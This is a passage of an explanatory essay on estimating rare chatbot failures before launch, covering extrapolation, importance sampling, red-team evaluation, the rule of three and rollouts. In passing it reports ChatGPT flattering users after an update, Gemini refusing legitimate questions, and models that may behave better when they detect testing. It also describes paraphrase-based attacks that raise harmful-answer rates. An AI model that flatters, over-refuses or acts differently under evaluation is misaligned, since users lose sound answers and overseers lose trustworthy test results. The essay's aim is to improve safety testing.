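| Average error, chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |

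The straight-line forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. But 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must have pulled up the average. Many of the probabilities were also so small that even a large miss made no practical difference. In absolute terms, the average error was under two percentage points.

The second row of the table may matter most. A forecast that is too low may lead a company to release a dangerous product, while one that is too high creates some unnecessary work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that lets testers penalise the two kinds of error differently. The bell curve does badly here because it mostly describes typical queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

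The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 10,000 queries at least 100 times each and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword, whatever the rest of the wording. The average forecasting error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

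In all these tests, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. Using 1,000 test queries to predict failures across a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. The researchers expect this to work, but nobody can check it before a launch, and the further the line is extended, the more a small error in its slope throws off the prediction.

### Why forecasts run high, and when they run low

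*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), explains why the straight line tends to overestimate. The method treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but by chance it may be one in 500 or one in 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the average of all the possibilities is about one in 1,780, so the top query is usually rarer than the method assumes. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest query, which the method treats as one in 100 when the average is about one in 105. The line therefore climbs too steeply, and the forecast at the far end is too high.

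This bias differs between models only in scale, and a different rule for assigning ranks would remove it. A company might prefer to keep it because it makes the estimates more cautious.

The opposite error, underestimating the worst case, is more worrying. Suppose an unusual kind of query makes up one in 100,000 of what people ask and is far more likely to cause a failure than any other kind. A sample of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, but millions of real queries will include it. A line fitted to the sample describes only the ordinary queries, and the true worst case may lie far above it. For example, a line fitted to the scores for ordinary cooking questions would not have led Google to the question about eating rocks.

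Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates with messages from real users. They took WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 messages gave a forecast about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 others, which was only about eight times as large. Even a short extrapolation can fail badly when the sample lacks the worst kind of message.

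They reduce the forecast error by changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small sample and a large remainder, use the sample to forecast the worst of the remainder, and adjust the model to shrink the error. They allow the training only to lower a query's risk, because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut it by a median factor of 3.3.

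The idea is clever, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The training set also has to contain some of the rare queries, so the method presumably wouldn't help with a question nobody had thought of.

### Cheaper ways to sample rare outputs

Multiplying token probabilities gives the chance of one exact answer. To estimate the chance of *any* harmful answer, testers have to sample many answers from the model and have a judge read them, which takes a lot of sampling and judging when only one in 10,000 is harmful.

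*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), reduces the cost with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. The researchers make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes harmful answers common. They collect answers from the unsafe version, then correct for the fact that the real model would have written them less often. With k answers, the estimate is

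p ≈ (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the unsafe version writes 500 answers, 250 of them are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful one. The real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the real model had written the 500 answers instead, probably none would have been harmful.

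In the study, the technique matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Direct sampling also revealed failures that a single answer per request had missed. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, always took the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

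Rewording a request can matter even more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A very precise estimate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for another. But combining the estimates for 30% of the paraphrases let the researchers predict the worst cases among the other 70% fairly reliably.

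Two other groups start from a version of the model in which the failure is common. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a copy stripped of its tendency to refuse. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model. This method distinguished requests the model occasionally obeys from ones it never obeyed in 100,000 tries, and it needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling.

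*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of failures that a company has tried to train away. The researchers compare the model before and after that training, then reverse the change and continue past the starting point until the failure is frequent enough to measure. In their main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through how long the code takes to run. Two thousand answers usually contained no failures, either before or after the training, so this test couldn't show whether the training had helped. The researchers' method needs about 1,000 graded answers to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

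All three techniques need access to a model's internal calculations or its full token probabilities. A company has this access to its own models, but outsiders have it only for models that anyone can download. Most of the experiments used small models and single questions. Angell and colleagues expect their method would extend to long conversations if another model played the user.

### When the public changes the questions

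Replaying conversations and extrapolating from near-failures both depend on test queries that resemble those people will send after release. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts in the mix of queries, and they note that people who want to cause harm may adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues found that such shifts caused only modest errors, but they compared successive versions of one chatbot, whose users probably kept making similar requests. They warn against assuming that the errors would stay modest after a sudden change in what a model can do.

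A viral failure can change the mix of user requests within hours. A forecast for Grok's image edits based on conversations from early December 2025 would have been far too low. A completely new feature has no past conversations to replay.

The extrapolation fails in a similar way. In the worked forecast, the worst of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of failing. If one person sends it, the expected number of failures is 0.017. If that person sees it fail and posts a screenshot, and 10,000 people retype the query, the expected number is about 170. The forecast gave the right failure probability for the query but could not predict the number of failures, because it assumed that people choose their queries independently.

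After a screenshot spreads, a company can still multiply the estimate of p by the number of copied attempts it fears, but only if everyone uses the same words. People who copy a trick soon start to vary it, as Grok's users did when they coached one another on prompts, and a paraphrase can be millions of times more likely to succeed.

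## What launch testing should cover

A company can grade only a limited number of answers before it launches a chatbot, so it has to choose which questions to test. Questions drawn from everyday use will show how often ordinary answers go wrong, but they will almost never include one about eating rocks. Testing strange questions may help the company avoid errors that would spread on social media, but if it tests nothing else, it could still launch a product that gives dangerous cleaning advice. The company needs a separate set of questions for each purpose, and it is a mistake to merge the results into one score.

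### Three test sets

| Test set | Inputs | What it can show | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Real or expected queries, drawn at random | How often everyday answers fail | Rare failures |
| Curious users | Jokes, trick questions, off-topic requests | Which failures people will find once they start looking | How often ordinary users meet them |
| Severe harm | Questions where a bad answer could injure someone or help a criminal | Whether dangerous answers are possible, and how easily people can get them | Harms the testers didn't think of |

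Testers can build the random sample by replaying recent conversations, and they can write much of the curious-user set from failures that have already gone viral. They could ask a parcel firm's chatbot for a poem, offer a car dealer's chatbot one dollar for a car, or type in satirical headlines as questions. A few prompts of each kind can be enough to find a failure, because many viral failures were frequent once somebody asked the right sort of question. If 20% of prompts of one kind fail, 14 of them have a 96% chance of including at least one failure, so thinking of the kinds is harder than writing enough prompts of each.

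For the severe-harm set, it makes sense for testers to list ways an answer might hurt someone, such as poisonous gas or an overdose, and then write ordinary questions that could lead there. For chlorine gas, one such question might be how to clean a washing machine. HealthBench used a similar method, in which physicians listed claims that a good answer should avoid. OpenAI also recommends targeted tests for rare but severe harms, although they take more manual work than replaying conversations.

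### Humanity's First Exam

The closest public example of a curious-user test set is *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark built from questions that models had failed. Kelly and colleagues started from viral errors in five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. In a pilot set of 500 prompts, a single prompt often mixed several skills, so they split the areas into 23 narrower abilities and wrote new prompts for each.

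*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the finished benchmark has 136 families of four related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right every time. Some of that drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right would all be right only about 89% of the time. But all five models could solve every family when they had several chances, so they seem to have had the ability but used it unreliably. Among 12 models chosen to represent the three big American developers, the stricter score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

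Consistency matters most when a model works through many steps without supervision. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, it is more likely than not to make at least one error in a 23-step task.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. A company whose chatbot accepts photographs therefore shouldn't rely on a text-only test.

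Google keeps 432 of the benchmark's 544 prompts private, because a developer could train a model on published ones. It is also running a public contest until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes. This organised probing seems a sensible way to keep the benchmark current. But the benchmark tests models on single questions without outside tools, so it could not have caught an AI Overview that repeated a joke from a web page. Companies have to test the whole product to catch errors like that.

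### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a company runs n random tests and none fails. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

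p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting Google's figure of one in 7 million at that confidence level would take about 21 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs 33 million tests.

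The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Engineering.com's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to show their reliability through test driving alone.

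Chatbot companies can run millions of automated queries in a short time, but they also need a way to grade the answers. If n queries produce no detected failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n when the grader detects every failure, but about 6/n when it detects only half.

Most published safety tests are far too small to support claims about rare harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520. If a model passes AdvBench without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing. Kaur recommends publishing the upper limit instead of only reporting that no harmful answers appeared, which would cost companies nothing.

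Related prompts count for less than separate ones. If testers write 40 requests and reword each 25 ways, they have 1,000 prompts, but a model that handles one version well will often handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 prompts are then worth roughly 294 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean test rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

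Sampling several answers to each prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which was tested on 328 prompts with five answers to each. For four prompts, at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That means between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful by this measure, and the report doesn't give enough detail to narrow the range. Users would want to know the share of harmful answers, rather than prompts, because answers are what they receive.

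The rule of three also limits the estimated error rate only for the mix of queries in the test. Twenty-one million error-free answers to sensible cooking questions don't show how often a chatbot will get questions about eating rocks wrong.

### Testing the red team

Random tests are a poor way to rule out the worst harms, which are often the ones that should decide whether a system launches. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) makes this point about self-driving cars, where the rarest events are often the most critical. It mentions simulations, tests of dangerous scenarios and measurements of near-collisions as ways to address this. For chatbots, the nearest equivalents are red teaming and extrapolation from near-failures.

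A red team that finds nothing may have faced a safe model, or it may not be very good. Kaur's remedy is to try the team on a model that testers already know to have the fault. Suppose the team finds a dangerous fault in 90% of campaigns against such a model and reports one in 10% of campaigns against an acceptable model. If it then reports nothing about a new model, the odds that the new model has the fault fall by a factor of nine:

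(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

If a red team reports a fault in 90% of campaigns against faulty models and 85% of campaigns against acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing reduces the odds that the model is faulty by only a third. Interpreting a clean result therefore requires knowing how often the team reports faults in acceptable models, as well as its success rate against faulty ones.

How much evidence the company needs depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times worse, and the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe, testing has to reduce the odds of danger a hundredfold. Three campaigns in which the better team found no failures would be enough. With random prompts, the company would need about 9,200 answers without a failure to shift the odds that much between a failure rate of one in 1,000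 and one in 2,000.

These figures are illustrative, and each campaign needs different people and no shared notes. A campaign of 100 prompts counts as one trial, because each prompt builds on what the team learned from earlier ones. A test that finds no errors is also weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

### Scoring each class separately

An overall score can look excellent while the product does badly on the questions that matter most, as Gemini's historical pictures showed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, write overall accuracy as a sum of two parts. If B is the share of use that falls in situations with too little data behind them, then

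overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered situations + B × accuracy in the rest.

Suppose B, the share of queries outside well-covered situations, is 5%, and a chatbot is right 99% of the time in well-covered situations and 60% of the time elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but that figure doesn't show that two-thirds of its errors come from 5% of queries.

Pal and colleagues tested their method on motion sensors and hospital records, not chatbots. They also found that the answer depends on how finely the situations are divided. Splitting 14 physical activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 situations, each with fewer examples. Chatbot testers must also decide how finely to divide questions, since sufficiently narrow classes would each contain only one. It seems best to split a class only where the harm or the system's behaviour is likely to differ.

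A random sample is often too thin to score the dangerous classes. Here is what 10,000 random queries would provide for three invented classes:

| Class | Share of use | Expected queries in the sample | 95% upper limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 90% | 9,000 | 0.03% |
| Doses of medicine | 1% | 100 | 3% |
| Poisoning emergencies | 0.1% | 10 | 26% |

(The last limit uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for ten queries.) A company that found no failures in this sample could still be giving bad advice in a quarter of poisoning emergencies.

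Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 requires 3,000 error-free answers about poisoning. A random sample of all traffic would need about 3 million queries to include that many. Drawing 3,000 queries at random from within the class and scoring them separately takes much less work. If anyone wants an overall figure, testers can weight the results by the class's share of traffic.

Pal and colleagues also allow for some situations mattering more than others. In the same spirit, a company could score each class by

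share of use × failure rate × harm per failure.

If 90% of questions are about everyday facts, the AI answers 2% of them wrongly, and each error has a harm of 1, that class scores 0.018 (0.9 × 0.02 × 1). If 0.1% of questions are about poisoning, the AI answers 1% of them wrongly, and each error has a harm of 10,000, that class scores 0.1 (0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000), more than five times as much. People will reasonably dispute the 10,000, but using an ordinary average also involves a judgement about harm, because it counts a wrong museum date and a wrong antidote as equally bad.

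### Estimating what a trial did not find

A trial can even provide some information about failures that it missed. Suppose a company runs 100,000 trial conversations, sorts the failures into types, and finds that 12 types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next conversation will contain an unseen type of failure at

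12 / 100,000 = 0.012%.

At 50 million conversations a day, that comes to about 6,000 conversations with failures of a type that no tester saw.

This works because the next conversation should be about as likely to reveal a new type of failure as a random one of the 100,000 would have been if it had come last. Of those conversations, 12 contained a type of failure that appeared in no other, so the chance is about 12 in 100,000.

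The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 such types. By chance alone, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 a day. The estimate also doesn't show how bad the unseen failures are or how many types there are. There might be 60 types that each occur 100 times a day, or thousands that each occur about once a day.

The estimate also depends on how testers sort errors into types. If they put all wrong dates in one type, fewer types will occur only once, and the estimate will be much lower and more reassuring than if they counted each wrong date as its own type.

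Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the method to automated software testing, treating new kinds of program behaviour as biologists treat new species. The inverse of the fraction is the expected wait for the next discovery. Here that is 100,000 / 12, or about 8,300 more conversations, which helps a company decide whether to extend the trial.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using its estimate of that probability to decide when to release software. The paper calls the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters with them, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the runs, so a company that wants a safety margin should add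 one.

The estimate also assumes that trial users behave like the public. For security testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes such an estimate as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources will find something the tester missed. A crowd on social media has far more resources than any trial and tries different things.

### What staged rollouts catch

Staged rollouts are good at catching common faults and limiting their damage. Suppose an update spoils one answer in 1,000 in a product that gives a billion answers a day, and the company takes three days to notice the fault and another day to reverse the update. A full release would produce 4 million bad answers, compared with 40,000 if only 1% of users had the update.

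A staged rollout helps only if each stage lasts longer than the company takes to notice a fault. When an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, the company didn't recognise the problem until two days after everyone had the update.

Opt-in trials have a further weakness, which is that the volunteers are too few and often too polite. Suppose one user in 1,000 enjoys trying to break a chatbot, each such person tries 20 inputs, and each input has a one-in-50,000 chance of hitting one particular absurd failure:

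| | Users | People probing | Inputs they try | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in trial | 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.004 |
| Public launch | 100 million | 100,000 | 2 million | 40 |

The real difference is probably larger. A volunteer who finds a silly answer fills in a feedback form, while someone on X can get a million views by posting it. People on X can also see what worked for others and improve on it, as Grok's users did. The glue answer became famous only after the full launch, despite Google's year of trials.

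A company could make a trial somewhat more like a public launch by paying testers for the strangest failures they find, letting them see each other's discoveries, and recruiting people who would notice different things, such as worshippers at a mosque that an image-captioning system might call a church. AI agents can also help, as Park and colleagues found. These steps would not fully reproduce a launch, but they would be a cheap improvement on asking volunteers for their general impressions.

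### Declining to answer and switching off

A company can fix the failures that testing finds or have the product decline certain questions. In the example from Pal and colleagues' formula, 10,000 queries would produce 295 errors, 200 of them among the 500 queries from poorly covered situations. If the chatbot declined all 500, it would avoid about two-thirds of its errors but also lose 300 correct answers.

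Whether withholding an AI answer is a good choice depends on what users get instead. Google says it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly. People searching for news still get the ordinary links, so they lose little. A chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing, and in an emergency, an instruction to call for help is better than a refusal.

Companies therefore need to test for needless refusals as well as bad answers. XSTest, one of the sets Kaur examined, includes 250 safe prompts for this purpose. For example, a chatbot should explain how to kill a frozen computer program, even though the question contains the word "kill". If a chatbot refuses none of these prompts, that shows only that it would refuse fewer than about 1.2% of similar ones, so this test would also benefit from more prompts.

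Some failures will get through whatever a company tests, so it also has to be able to stop them quickly. The record so far is mixed:

| Failure | First broad measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| DPD's chatbot swears | AI part of the chat switched off | Immediate, according to DPD |
| Gemini's historical pictures | Pictures of people paused | 2 days after the first viral posts |
| GPT-4o's flattery | System prompt changed, then a rollback | 2 days after the full release, with the rollback complete after about 4 |
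| Grok's sexualised edits | Image requests limited to subscribers | About 9 days after Musk's posts |

DPD and Google could each turn off one feature and leave the rest running, which probably made the decision easier. Before launch, a company can decide which features it can switch off separately and who may do so outside working hours. It should also rehearse a rollback to learn how long it takes, and test whether blocking one question also blocks obvious rewordings. After Google removed AI Overviews about liver tests, obvious rewordings could still bring them up.

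### Embarrassment and harm

People who test a chatbot for embarrassing answers could be looking for dangerous ones instead. Aharon Horwitz, whose company supplied the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, thought its critics were worrying about pranks that real shoppers don't try. The problem is worse because ridiculous errors get more headlines, so a company that takes its priorities from the headlines will spend too much time on answers like the advice to eat rocks and too little on dangerous advice about bleach.

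Fixes for embarrassing errors can damage the product, as Google's tuning of Gemini did. The reminder that kept Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on topic also made it refuse many legitimate questions.

Lei and colleagues see harmless mistakes as a warning that a model may also make expensive ones. Kelly and colleagues, who chose embarrassing failures for their benchmark, argue that if a model occasionally fails at easy tasks, people can't tell where it is safe to use, and businesses can't give it work that has to be right every time.

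Ridicule can also reduce trust. Antino Kim and Jingjing Zhang's research on early errors supports this, but it doesn't show how much one viral screenshot reduces trust among people who have never used the product.

AI Overviews do get facts wrong, so someone who trusts them less after the glue answer and checks the links more often is probably better off. The loss of trust may hurt Google, but that is separate from harm to users.

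The two sides disagree less about testing than about repairs. A few hundred trick questions cost little to write and grade, so almost any company can afford them alongside a serious search for dangerous answers. Repairs take engineers' time and can make the AI refuse harmless requests, so it is more important to know whether a silly failure has a serious cause before trying to fix it.

One way to check whether a silly error points to a dangerous one is to ask a serious version of the same question. After the answer about eating rocks, testers could have asked how many apricot kernels a person should eat each day. The kernels can cause cyanide poisoning, but some websites recommend them. If the system repeated that advice, the rocks answer would have exposed a dangerous tendency to repeat whatever page matched the question, and engineers should fix that before almost anything else. If the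 system handled the apricot kernels and a few dozen similar questions well, the rocks answer would be mostly an embarrassment, and the company could reasonably choose a narrow fix that doesn't affect ordinary questions.
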